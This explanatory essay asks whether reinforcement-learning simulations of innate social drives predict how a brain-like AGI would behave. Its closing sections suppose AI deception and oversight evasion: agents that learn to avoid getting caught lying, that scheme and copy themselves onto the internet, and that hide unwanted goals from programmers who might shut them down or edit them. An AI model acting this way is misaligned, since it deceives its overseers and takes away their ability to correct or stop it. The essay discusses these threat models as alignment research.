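# Do simulations with current reinforcement-learning algorithms predict how a brain-like AGI would behave?

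## What is being simulated, and what it is meant to predict

A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and makes decisions using the same broad algorithms as the human brain. Some researchers who expect one to be built are looking for a way to make it care about people, and they take humans as their starting point. People have innate drives, which are built-in sources of reward and punishment such as hunger, pain and sympathy, and these drives sometimes lead to compassion, honesty and respect for other people's wishes. A programmer could try to write similar drives into the AGI.

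Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked on this proposal for years and finds its results hard to foresee. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he calls the effects of one such drive tricky to think through, those of another harder, and those of both together harder still. One remedy is to try the drives out in simulated agents first. Byrnes concedes in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* that safety research would be easiest with real AGI code to run tests on. That code does not exist, so tests today have to use current reinforcement-learning algorithms, usually in small networks and for a short time. It is an open question whether a finding from such a simulation still holds in a different and far more capable learner with the same drives.

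### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods by which an agent learns from reward. At each time step *t*, the agent observes a situation *s*, takes an action *a*, and receives a numerical reward *r*. The code that computes this number, called the reward function, is often only a few lines long but matters a great deal. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games. AlphaZero gets better and better at winning when the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the same algorithm gets better and better at losing if the signs are swapped.

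Training pushes the agent towards actions that bring a high total of future reward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The policy is the learned mapping from situations to actions. The value function *V*(*s*) is the learned estimate of how large *G* will be from situation *s* onwards. A common way to learn it, temporal-difference learning, compares the estimate before a step with what the agent finds after it:

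$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$

If δ is positive, things went better than estimated, so the learning rule (the procedure that changes the network's connection strengths) raises *V*(*s*) slightly. In a corridor with a reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.9, the square next to the reward settles at a value of 1, the one before it at 0.9, and the one before that at 0.81. Information about the reward thus spreads back to places where nothing rewarding happens yet. Many algorithms also use δ to train the policy. These are called actor-critic methods, where the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic.

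The reward function shapes the agent during training, but the agent chooses its actions using what it has learned from past rewards. This makes no difference in a familiar corridor, but in an unfamiliar one the agent will follow its learned estimates even when they are wrong.

A model-free agent acts from stored values or habits. DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind introduced in 2013 to play Atari games, learns a value for every available action and takes the action with the highest value. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an actor-critic algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. Once an update has raised or lowered the probability of a sampled action by a set proportion, commonly a fifth, PPO removes the incentive to move it further. A model-based agent also has a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next, and uses it to evaluate actions before taking them. MuZero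 searches through a tree of predicted moves before each choice. Dreamer trains its actor and critic largely on sequences generated by its world model, but the usual versions then act directly from the policy, without searching.

### Byrnes's picture of the brain

Byrnes set out his view of the brain in a series of posts that he began in 2022 and has since revised. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* he sorts brain regions by whether they "learn from scratch", meaning that they start life with useless random outputs and become useful only through experience. He estimates that more than 90% of human brain volume does so, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He calls this the Learning Subsystem and says it has billions or trillions of adjustable parameters. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. The genome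 specifies its circuits, which run reflexes and send reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. In his view, squirrels and humans have vaguely similar learning algorithms. The squirrel learns to bury nuts because its brainstem rewards nut-burying, while the human brainstem rewards high social status, among many other things.

An innate drive in this scheme differs from a goal that a person could state. Wanting to get out of debt is a learned goal, and the Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt. The genome also cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent "debt" or "friend". Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, connect these concepts to the Steering Subsystem. There are perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, and each learns to predict a particular Steering Subsystem signal from whatever the person is currently thinking.

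*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 6. Big picture of motivation* describes how a decision is then made. The Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, produces a thought, which may be a plan, a memory or a tune. The Thought Assessors convert it into a scorecard of predictions, for example that a sweet taste is likely soon and pain is unlikely. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information, such as hunger or injury, and produces an overall verdict called the valence. A thought with good valence persists and can control the muscles, while one with bad valence disappears and another replaces it. Byrnes gives the example of a fish swimming home to its cave, with a path to a feeding reef on its right. The thought of turning right arises, and depending on its valence, the fish either turns or goes back to its earlier plan.

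In RL terms, the Thought Generator is roughly the actor and the world model together, and the Thought Assessor that predicts valence is the critic, so Byrnes calls the whole system actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. He acknowledges that the fit is loose. The Steering Subsystem can overrule the critic. For example, if the critic predicts that a situation will be bad for an animal short of salt, but another Thought Assessor predicts the taste of salt, the Steering Subsystem changes the valence to good. RL textbooks also tend to assume that reward depends only on states and actions, whereas Byrnes holds that in the brain it also depends on what the animal is thinking.

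In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes refers to a "yet-to-be-invented variation on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning". He wrote in an earlier announcement, *"Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" series just finished*, that brain-like AGI would differ from any known algorithm, but that its safety-relevant aspects would have much in common with actor-critic model-based RL with a multi-dimensional value function. This is a conjecture about an algorithm that nobody has written, but if it is right, today's algorithms may share some of the parts that matter for safety.

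Many people reject this picture of the brain. By Byrnes's rough count in the *New version* post, most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, would deny that the cortex learns from scratch. So would the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and anyone who thinks evolution "pretrained" the cortex. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and, with less certainty, Jeff Hawkins as agreeing with him. When a reader asked why one should think the brain runs on reinforcement learning, he called the claim "definitely controversial" and attributed much of the disagreement to how broadly people define the term. In a sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk, a researcher who had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain calls the theory "far from validated in its details". If evolution also built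 modules for reasoning about other minds into the cortex, then a simulated network that starts from random weights is a poor model of the brain from the first day of training, whatever drives it has.

### Two social drives and a typical test

Most of the attention goes to two drives, which come from a hypothetical brain circuit that Byrnes proposed in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

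*Social drives 1* (2025) describes Sympathy Reward as positive reward when a friend or an admired person seems to feel pleasure, and negative reward when that person seems to feel displeasure. Believing that the person feels this way is enough to trigger it, so bad news about a friend on another continent also hurts.

*Social drives 2* (2025) describes Approval Reward, which arises when another person is thinking about you. Their good feelings are then rewarding to you, and their bad feelings are punishing. Byrnes argues that this leads people to seek credit and admiration, avoid blame and follow norms. He also traces pride to Approval Reward, because imagined onlookers count too.

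Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward each have a counterpart for enemies, which rewards seeing them suffer or picking fights with them. Byrnes would leave those two counterparts out of an AGI. He wants to include Approval Reward because he distrusts Sympathy Reward on its own. In the *Notes*, he suggests that a powerful AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everybody to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward is supposed to counteract this through pride and respect for people's preferences.

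To test a drive in simulation, a researcher writes it as a term of the reward function, trains a small agent, and then watches the agent in situations it has not met before. Suppose the agent lives on a grid with a companion who is sometimes in distress. The reward at each step might be

$r_t = f_t - \lambda \, v_t \, d_t$

where *f* is food eaten, *d* is the companion's level of distress, *v* is 1 if the companion is in view and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the drive. The researcher trains the agent with PPO for a few million steps and repeats the run with several random seeds (the numbers that fix chance elements such as the starting weights). Other runs with λ = 0 serve as a comparison. Then come the new situations: a different layout, say, or a second companion, or a rescue that costs more food than any did in training. The published simulations of social drives vary this scheme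 in many ways.

If the trained agent turns its back whenever the companion is in distress, its behavior still fits the reward function. The punishment stops when *v* = 0, so looking away works as well as helping and takes less effort. Byrnes expects the same of people, since Sympathy Reward gives them a reason to avert their gaze as well as a reason to relieve suffering. In *Social drives 1*, he tries to explain why anyone keeps looking. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant for people to imagine themselves as visibly compassionate. A simulation that contains only Sympathy Reward would leave out this incentive to keep looking.

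Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure that looks similar from outside. The agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one the training reward was meant to teach. Suppose that in every training layout the companion's distress ended when the agent pulled a lever, and the lever always stood beside a red door. In a new layout, the lever is elsewhere. The agent quickly finds its way to the red door and stays there while the companion suffers in plain view. The definition requires competence because an agent that blundered into walls would have lost its skill, and we could not infer its goal from its behaviour.

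The two failures also need different remedies. An agent that looks away is getting as much reward as it can, so only a change to the reward function or the environment will stop it. The reward function already penalizes an agent at the red door, so the fault lies in the training situations or in the learner. Reporting only that "the sympathetic agent failed to help" doesn't distinguish these failures, and the difference matters a lot for predicting how a brain-like AGI would behave.

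### Where the simulated learner differs from the target

The table compares a typical small simulation with the system Byrnes has in mind. The left column describes common practice, though individual studies depart from it. Much of the right column is his theory.

| | Typical simulation | Brain-like AGI, on Byrnes's account |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | One gradient-based procedure, such as PPO's | Several at once: supervised learning for the Thought Assessors, reinforcement and predictive learning for the Thought Generator |
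| World model | None, or a model of one small environment | A large model of the world, of other people and of itself, built up by predicting sensory input |
| Planning | None, or a search over the next few moves | Comparison of whole plans in thought, one after another |
| Continual learning | Usually stops before the test begins | Goes on for as long as the system runs |
| Size | Often fewer than ten million parameters | Billions or trillions, if it matches the brain |
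| Length of experience | Millions of steps in one or a few environments | Perhaps comparable to a human life (thirty years is about a billion seconds), in an open world |
| Source of the reward | The simulator's true state | Hardwired circuits that read learned predictions about the current thought |

Some of these differences are matters of degree, and a researcher with more computing power can shrink them. Others change what the test measures.

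Continual learning is one of those. Researchers usually train an agent, freeze its weights, and then test it. According to Asterisk, no current AI is capable of fully continuous learning. In Byrnes's scheme, by contrast, the agent unlearns a desire once that desire stops predicting reward. The agent at the red door would find that pulling at nothing brings no relief, and would presumably drop the habit. Tests on frozen agents may therefore make goal misgeneralisation look more durable than it would be in an agent that keeps learning. But continual learning could also remove good habits. If an agent helps when out of its companion's sight only because it generalised from cases where the companion was in view, it earns no reward for that help and could unlearn it. A capable agent might also do irreversible damage before it was corrected.

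The grid-world formula takes the companion's distress directly from the simulator, but a brain has no such access. Byrnes gives the example of a spider. The genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that a person has reason to believe is under the bed. If the reward came only from the detector, closing one's eyes would end the punishment. He therefore proposes that the brain generalises upstream of the reward signal as well as downstream of it, so that a learned predictor, trained on visible spiders, fires at the thought of a hidden one and triggers real punishment. Sympathy for an absent friend works the same way. In such a system, the reward function itself changes as the agent learns. It can therefore fail in ways that a formula based on true distress cannot, for instance by extending sympathy to teddy bears or withdrawing it from people whom the agent has come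 to regard as automata. Byrnes also thinks that humans have dozens of innate drives acting at once, whereas the grid-world formula has two terms.

Planning and the world model matter most when we interpret the behaviors a simulation doesn't show. In the pessimistic half of a dialogue in the *Notes*, Byrnes worries that a superintelligent AI that craves human admiration would brainwash people into adoring fans. The absence of brainwashing from grid-world results is no evidence that an AGI wouldn't do it, because the grid has no brainwashing action, and even if there were one, a model-free agent could not plan to use it beforehand.

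Byrnes believes that flexible intelligence requires a massively scaled-up Learning Subsystem. He points to the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum and makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These volumes don't show whether a larger learner with the same drives would act on them differently.

Byrnes warns that nobody can "blithely assume that the same drives will yield the same behaviors" in an AGI as in people, because human social drives have always operated together with a human body, human culture and human speed. Like an AGI, a simulated agent on a grid has no human upbringing, but the two have little else in common.

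### Can, tends to, will reliably

People draw conclusions of quite different strength from the same experiment, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

The weakest claim is that a drive can fail in a certain way. One well-documented run establishes this for the learner tested, and refutes the claim that the reward function guarantees good behaviour whatever the learner. How likely an AGI is to fail the same way depends on the cause. If the agent looks away because that is the easiest way to end the punishment, a more capable optimiser has the same incentive and more ways to act on it. If the agent ignores its companion because a tiny network can't distinguish the companion from a piece of wall, better perception will probably remove the failure. A demonstration is therefore much more useful when the researcher has worked out why the agent failed.

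A stronger conclusion is that the drive tends to produce a certain behaviour. One run is not enough to show this. The researcher needs many seeds, several environments and a comparison with λ = 0. The result is a frequency, such as help in 70% of trials with the drive and 20% without it (invented numbers), and it depends on the drive, the algorithm and the environment together. Expecting the same tendency in a brain-like AGI means assuming that none of the differences in the table reverses it. The direction of an effect may well carry over even if its size does not. Byrnes argues, for instance, that there must be some range of strengths in which Sympathy Reward is useful without overwhelming every other motive, and he admits that he does not know where it lies. A simulation could show such a range on a grid, but it could not establish what value of λ to use in an AGI, where the other rewards,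 their scale and the learner would all be different.

A safety case would need to show that the drive will produce the behaviour reliably, which is by far the hardest conclusion to establish because it concerns rare cases. If a researcher runs *n* independent trials and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After a hundred trials without a failure, the rate could still be 3%, and lowering that limit to one in a thousand takes about three thousand trials. Even then, the limit applies only to further trials of the same program, in situations drawn the same way. An AGI operating in the world would constantly meet situations that are out of distribution, meaning unlike those in its training. Byrnes expects a world with superintelligent AI to be out of distribution even for what we know about people, although people have had the drives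 in question all along. Running more seeds on the same grid does not address this problem. To apply the result to an AGI, researchers would need an independent reason to think that the small learner and the large one respond to the drive alike.

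## Theory: when the same reward gives different behaviour

### Where the choice of algorithm makes no difference

In one setting, theory guarantees that the choice of algorithm makes no difference to how much reward an agent ends up earning. The best-known result concerns Q-learning, the method from which DQN descends. A Q-learning agent stores an action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every situation and action. This is its estimate of the total discounted reward that follows if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then acts as well as it can. When a step takes the agent from *s* to *s′* with reward *r*, it changes a single entry:

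$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards what the agent has just experienced.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal action values, written *Q*\*. The proof needs the following conditions:

- The world has finitely many situations and actions, and the agent can tell the situations apart.
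- Rewards are bounded. The average reward and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current situation and action, and they never change.
- The agent keeps a look-up table with a separate entry for each pair of situation and action.
- It tries every action in every situation infinitely often.
- For each pair, the learning rates on successive tries add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

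A rate of 1/*n* on the *n*th try satisfies the last condition. The rates have to add up to infinity so that the agent can recover from a bad starting estimate, and their squares have to add up to a finite number so that noise in the rewards eventually averages out. Programmers often use a constant rate such as 0.1, which fails the condition on squares. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the guarantee in much the same form, for finite worlds with a table, enough exploration and suitable learning rates.

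The proof uses an imaginary card game, which also helps to explain what happens when a condition fails. Suppose the agent writes each experience on a card (situation, action, reward, next situation) and puts it on top of a pile. The bottom card holds the arbitrary values that the table started with. To play action *a* in situation *s*, a player searches down from the top for a card with that situation and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next situation and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player throws the card away and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting value and stops. Watkins and Dayan showed that the entries in the agent's table are always exactly the optimal action values of this game, which is built from the agent's past experience.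 Under the conditions above, the game comes to resemble the real world as the pile grows.

Any two agents that reach the optimum earn the same expected reward in the world where they trained, whether they got there by Q-learning, by planning with a perfect world model or by luck. This is because *Q*\* fixes the highest total reward that any policy can expect from each situation, and an optimal policy is one that achieves it.

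Agents with the same reward can still behave differently. Watkins and Dayan point out that *Q*\* is unique but there may be several optimal policies. In the grid world with the distressed companion, suppose that turning away and pulling the lever that relieves the companion each take one step. Both end the punishment equally fast, so one optimal agent may always help and another never.

Behaviour doesn't depend on the algorithm only if one action is clearly better than the others. Suppose the *Q*\* value of helping is higher than that of looking away by *g*. The agent then loses at least *g* each time it looks away. If its expected total reward is within ε of the optimum, it can look away at most ε/*g* times on average, with later occasions discounted like later rewards. For a gap of 0.5 and a shortfall of 0.05, the limit is 0.1 times.

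The same reasoning applies when the wrong action earns more reward. If looking away earns more than helping because it takes less effort, every learner that gets close enough to the optimum will look away, including a brain-like AGI in the same world with the same reward function. Theory best supports transfer from simulations to a brain-like AGI for failures of this type, where the bad behaviour earns the most reward.

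Some standard algorithms don't converge to *Q*\* unless they eventually stop exploring. Sarsa, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994, updates its values using the action the agent takes next, even if that action is random, whereas Q-learning uses the best next action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a textbook example in which an agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff and sometimes takes a random step. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which runs along the edge, so its random steps occasionally send it over. Sarsa's values take those falls into account, so it learns a safer route further from the edge. Both agents have the same reward function and a full table of values.

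If the agent gradually stops taking random steps, Sarsa also converges to the shortest route. Convergence proofs for such methods therefore have to specify the exploration in more detail, as Singh and colleagues (2000) note in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. More generally, Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that learning criteria which agree in an ordinary decision problem can select different policies when the executed action may differ from the chosen one. A brain-like AGI would presumably keep exploring for as long as it ran, so such differences might never disappear.

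### Conditions that fail in practice

Hardly any simulation meets the condition on visits. An agent, a companion and three movable objects on a ten-by-ten grid can be arranged in 100⁵, or ten billion, ways if objects may share a square. A run of five million steps can visit at most 0.05% of them. Learning makes the coverage worse, because an agent that has found something good tries the alternatives less often. In the card game, an action that the agent never tried has no cards, so the search reaches the bottom and returns the starting value. An agent whose table began with zeros will therefore value an untried rescue at zero, however strong its sympathy drive.

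When there are too many situations for a table, researchers use a neural network instead, which estimates the value of a new situation from similar old ones. This breaks another condition for convergence, and Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table. The resulting error depends partly on the size of the network. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a simple case in which the agent only evaluates a fixed policy, estimating value as a weighted sum of features of the situation. Temporal-difference learning ends with an error that more training will not remove if there are fewer features than situations, but that error is zero if there are more.

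*Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (2019) also contains convergence proofs for multi-layer networks. The proofs depend on overparametrisation, meaning that the network has so many weights that its output changes almost linearly as they change during training. These results suggest that a larger learner can come closer to the optimum of its training environment, but they do not show what it would do outside that environment.

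A new test layout breaks the requirement that the world never change, because the cards from before the change stay in the pile and still describe the old layout. A restricted view has a similar effect even when nothing changes. An agent that sees only part of the grid can't tell whether the companion behind the wall is calm or distressed, so the same view will lead to different rewards on different occasions.

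An agent's environment also changes when other agents in it are learning. Suppose that two sympathetic agents share the grid with one suffering animal. Either agent can relieve it, which gives both a reward of 1, but the one that helps loses 0.2. If one always helps, the other does best to stand by, since it gets 1 while the helper gets 0.8. The reverse is equally stable. Neither agent has a fixed *Q*\* to converge to, because its best action depends on what the other has learned so far, and which one ends up helping may depend on early accidents or on who learns faster. One run could therefore seem to show that sympathy makes an agent help, and another that it makes the same agent stand by. An AGI would live among people who adjust to it, so it would not have a fixed environment either.

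### What training leaves open

Tests of innate drives mostly involve new situations, where the training rewards may not determine what the agent will do, because many value functions can agree on everything that happened in training but differ in other situations.

The red door from the earlier example is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that reaching the lever beside the door was worth 1 in training and that the agent estimates value as

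$V = w_L x_L + w_D x_D$

where $x_L$ is 1 if the lever is present, $x_D$ is 1 if the door is present, and both are 0 otherwise. Since lever and door always appeared together, training requires only that the two weights add up to 1, and infinitely many pairs of weights do.

The learning rule determines which pair of weights the agent learns. Temporal-difference learning changes each weight by the product of the prediction error, the learning rate and the feature's strength. Here the two features are equally strong, so both weights change by the same amount and training leaves the difference between them unchanged. The last row of the table sets the door's strength to $x_D = 3$, as might happen if the door filled more of the agent's view.

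| Starting weights (lever, door) | Weights after training | Value of lever and door together | Value of lever alone | Value of door alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, −0.4 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| −0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0, 0, with a more conspicuous door | 0.1, 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The predictions in every row are perfect during training. When a new layout separates the lever from the door, the agent in the second row goes to the lever, while the agents in the last two rows go to the door. The second and third rows differ only in their starting weights, which are set by the random seed.

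A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one solution that fits the data rather than another. In the table, it consists of the starting weights and the strength of the features. In a deep network, the architecture, the learning rule and the order of experiences all contribute. *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks* (2022) traces one such difference between algorithms to their update rules. After each interaction, a Q-learning agent changes only the output for the action it chose, raising it if the estimate was too low and lowering it if it was too high. Agents trained by policy optimisation, the family that includes PPO, do not have this restriction. In a toy example, the two kinds of agent behave fundamentally differently even though their policies have the same values. A brain-like AGI would have yet another learning rule and different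 perception, so its inductive bias would probably differ from that of a PPO agent on a grid, but nobody can calculate that bias because the algorithm does not exist.

Checking the agent's value estimates in the training world doesn't reveal the problem. For estimates that are weighted sums of features, *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2024) proves that the learning process may have infinitely many solutions, all of which give the same value estimates for the situations in that process. Extra features can remove the error that a small learner cannot avoid, but they also leave more weights that the training data doesn't determine.

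The same thing happens in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues repeatedly trained systems for tasks such as reading medical images and processing language, varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The models scored about equally well on ordinary test data but diverged on tests under other conditions. These systems had no rewards or actions, so the sizes of the differences are weak evidence of how much agents would differ. But the same reasoning applies to agents, because a value function also has to fit a limited set of experiences.

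D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the solution that scores best in training is itself the wrong one. Models trained the same way should then share the defect. Looking away from a distressed companion is a structural failure when the reward function favours it, so it should appear with every seed that trains well. Going to the red door results from underspecification, so it may not appear with some seeds.

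Agreement between seeds is still weak evidence that the training data determined the behaviour. In the last row of the table, small random starting weights would make almost no difference, and nearly every seed would produce an agent that goes to the door. A learner whose perception favoured levers would go to the lever just as consistently. Running more seeds of the same algorithm can't reveal a bias that all of them share.

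More informative training can remove this ambiguity. If one training layout separates the two objects, and the agent finds that the lever alone gives a reward of 1 and the door alone gives 0, the only weights that fit are 1 and 0, regardless of the seed or how conspicuous the door is. Any learner, large or small, that fits this experience must value the lever and not the door in that layout. Transfer is therefore more plausible for distinctions that training forced both learners to make. But researchers can only build in distinctions they have thought of, and an AGI in the open world would meet many others.

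A planning agent has the same problem, because it also has to learn its world model. A planner that has only seen relief beside a red door may predict relief at the next red door. But it has more data to correct this mistake, because every observation can train its world model, including those that bring no reward.

### Two levers and a picture

An agent may also have the evidence it needs and fail to use it. Suppose that pressing lever A helps a companion, for which the agent's sympathy drive gives a reward of +1, and pressing lever B delivers food worth 0.5. Each trial ends after one press, so later rewards play no part. After long training, the agent has stored values of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and it always presses A. Somebody then rewires lever A so that it hurts the companion, which the drive scores at −1. The agent watches this happen without pressing either lever.

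A model-free agent that picks the higher stored value goes straight back to pressing A. Its learning rule updates the value of an action only when the agent takes it, and it took none while it watched. With a learning rate of 0.1, each new press moves the value a tenth of the way towards −1, so after *n* presses the value is

$Q_n(A) = -1 + 2 \times 0.9^n$

The card game gives the same formula, since 0.9ⁿ is the chance of skipping all *n* new cards and landing on an old one. The value falls from 1 to 0.8, then 0.62, then 0.458, which is below the 0.5 for food. So the agent presses A three times before it switches, hurting the companion and being punished each time.

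After a planner with the same drive updates its world model with what it saw, the model predicts −1 for lever A and 0.5 for lever B, so the planner never presses A. Rats deprived of salt can make a comparable switch without new trials. A researcher who tested only the model-free agent might conclude that the drive was too weak to protect the companion, which would be false for the planner.

The number three comes from the constant learning rate. A rate of 1/*n* satisfies the convergence theorem, which guarantees optimal behaviour in an unchanging world, but it makes the stored value the plain average of the results of all presses so far. After a thousand presses that helped, it would take 334 that hurt to bring that average below 0.5, so the agent would react to the change about a hundred times more slowly.

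Planning can also cause a failure. Suppose lever A works properly again, but the sympathy drive responds to the sight of a relieved face, as an innate circuit plausibly might. A picture of a relieved face then also gives a reward of +1. Effort subtracts 0.2 from the reward for pressing the lever and 0.05 from the reward for looking at the picture, leaving 0.8 and 0.95. A planner that knows about the picture therefore looks at it, while its companion keeps suffering. A model-free agent that has never tried the picture still has a stored value of zero for it, so it keeps pressing the lever.

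This protection lasts only as long as the model-free agent rarely experiments. If, on one trial in ten, it chooses at random among the two levers and the picture, it will look at the picture about once in thirty trials. With a learning rate of 0.1, the picture's stored value after *n* looks is 0.95 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which passes 0.8 at the eighteenth look, after about 540 trials on average. The agent would therefore nearly always still be helpful at the end of a 300-trial run, but would nearly always be looking at the picture by the end of a 2,000-trial run.

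The picture is the optimal choice under this reward function, so the convergence theorem implies that Q-learning will eventually learn to choose it. A planning agent can choose it without ever having tried it. Helpful behaviour in a model-free agent is therefore poor evidence that the drive is safe in a planner, even though the model-free agent behaved worse than the planner after the rewiring.

Whether a brain-like AGI would choose the picture depends on how it evaluates its plans. The planner in the example predicts the reward itself. In Byrnes's scheme, learned Thought Assessors react to the thought of a plan, and the thought of a picture might or might not activate a predictor that had learned from real faces. Other drives would also affect the choice. For instance, Approval Reward could make it unpleasant to imagine someone watching. The example shows that a planner can fail in this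 way, but not how often one with Byrnes's architecture would.

### How sharp the division is

One objection to the example is that it treats model-free agents and planners as two separate kinds. In *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi discussed a textbook that compares model-based agents to what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour, and model-free agents to habit. He suggested that this idea of goal-directed behaviour is linked to the one Rohin Shah had discussed in essays on AI safety. Shah replied in a comment that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, are model-free but still seem fairly goal-directed, and that he sees the difference as a smooth spectrum. Shimi quotes an example of Shah's that illustrates the difficulty, in which one tic-tac-toe player searches for the best move, another looks it up in a giant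 table, and both play exactly the same game.

The result with the levers also depends on how the agent was trained and what counted as its situation, not just on the type of algorithm. Suppose somebody had rewired the levers many times during training and the agent's situation included its recent observations. The table would then contain a separate entry for pressing A after seeing A hurt the companion. That entry would have settled at −1, so the model-free agent would not press A either.

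In 1992, Watkins and Dayan described a continuum between learning from each experience once and planning with a world model. An agent that remembers its experiences can replay them to update its values again. If it replays them endlessly, it learns the best actions for the sample of the world it has observed, which are the same actions a planner would calculate from a world model fitted to that sample. Current algorithms fall at various points between these extremes. For example, DQN replays stored experiences, and Dreamer learns largely from experiences generated by its world model.

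Replaying real memories would not help the agent at the rewired lever, because every press of A it remembers had a good outcome. A world model could supply imagined presses with the new outcome. Suppose the agent rehearses *k* of these before its next real choice, and each changes the stored value as a real press would. The agent then hurts the companion three times if *k* is 0, twice if *k* is 1, once if *k* is 2, and never if *k* is 3 or more. If it rehearses looking at the picture instead, its behaviour does not change until *k* reaches 18, when the stored value of looking at the picture exceeds that of pressing the lever.

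An agent with very little planning therefore fails at the rewired lever, one that rehearses between 3 and 17 times behaves well in both situations, and one that rehearses more abandons its companion for the picture. The payoffs are invented, and different ones would move these thresholds. Still, researchers who tried 0, 5 and 10 rehearsals would see behaviour improve and then stay good, and they would be wrong to expect the same at 50. They can increase planning step by step and watch for changes, but behaviour may still change suddenly, because the agent takes whichever action has the higher value and a small shift in the values can reverse its choice.

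## Arguments for and against reasoning from weak learners to strong ones

The thresholds in the last example are easy to calculate because the agent has three options and a one-line learning rule. Nobody can calculate such thresholds for a brain-like AGI, so people who disagree about the value of simulations mostly rely on general arguments about what weak and strong learners have in common and how well similar inferences have worked in other sciences.

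### Lying and getting caught

Suppose that an AGI's reward function penalises lies. It can only penalise the lies that somebody detects, so a penalty for lying works exactly like a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes makes this point in *Reward Function Design* (2025), a collection of his working concepts, and it leads to an argument against trusting simulations:

1. A penalty for detected lies can teach an agent to be honest or to avoid detection.
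2. An honest agent and one that merely avoids detection behave alike until they find a lie that would go unnoticed.
3. Weak agents seldom find such lies, and strong ones often will.
4. The honesty of a weak agent is therefore poor evidence that a strong agent with the same reward function would be honest.

Honest behavior in tests of weaker agents could be a misleading guide to how a stronger one would behave. Suppose an agent gains 1 point from each lie and loses 5 if the lie is detected. If the probability of detection is *p*, a lie gains 1 − 5*p* points on average, so lying benefits the agent only when *p* is below 0.2. Researchers might test agents that would be caught in 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of their lies and find all of them honest. An agent clever enough to be caught only 5% of the time would gain an average of 0.75 points per lie.

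Byrnes expects a strong agent to learn gradually to scheme, by which he means pretending to be cooperative while looking for chances to escape control. In his account, the agent bends a rule in some small, deniable way, nobody notices, and it gets its reward. After enough of these episodes, it has learned that breaking rules unnoticed is good in general, and it eventually extends this lesson to copying itself onto the internet.

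The best reply is that a researcher can give a weak agent the ability it lacks. Instead of waiting for a PPO agent to invent an undetectable lie, the researcher can add a room without a camera and set *p*, the chance that a lie is caught, to 0.05 there. If the agent explores enough, it will lie in that room, which shows with little effort that the penalty doesn't teach honesty. This works for any strategy that someone can describe in advance. The weakness of current agents is therefore a strong reason not to infer honesty from their good behaviour, but a much weaker reason not to use them to find faults in a reward function.

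### The usual debugging loop

RL researchers already cope with badly chosen rewards through what Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, calls the usual agent debugging loop. They train the agent and see what it does. If they don't like the result, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes gives the example of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that scored points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course. A programmer could respond by rewarding the boat for passing waypoints, or by deleting the green blocks it was collecting.

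Testing innate drives in simulation is a case of the same loop. Researchers revise a drive that makes small agents misbehave and keep one that doesn't. Byrnes calls the loop a great approach for today, but he expects it to fail catastrophically in the end:

1. The loop corrects only those faults that programmers notice and can still undo.
2. Good planners allow for obstacles. Someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, and an AGI that expects its programmers to shut it down or edit it can plan around that too.
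3. An AGI that wants something its programmers don't want therefore has a reason to hide this, and to put a copy of itself out of their reach.
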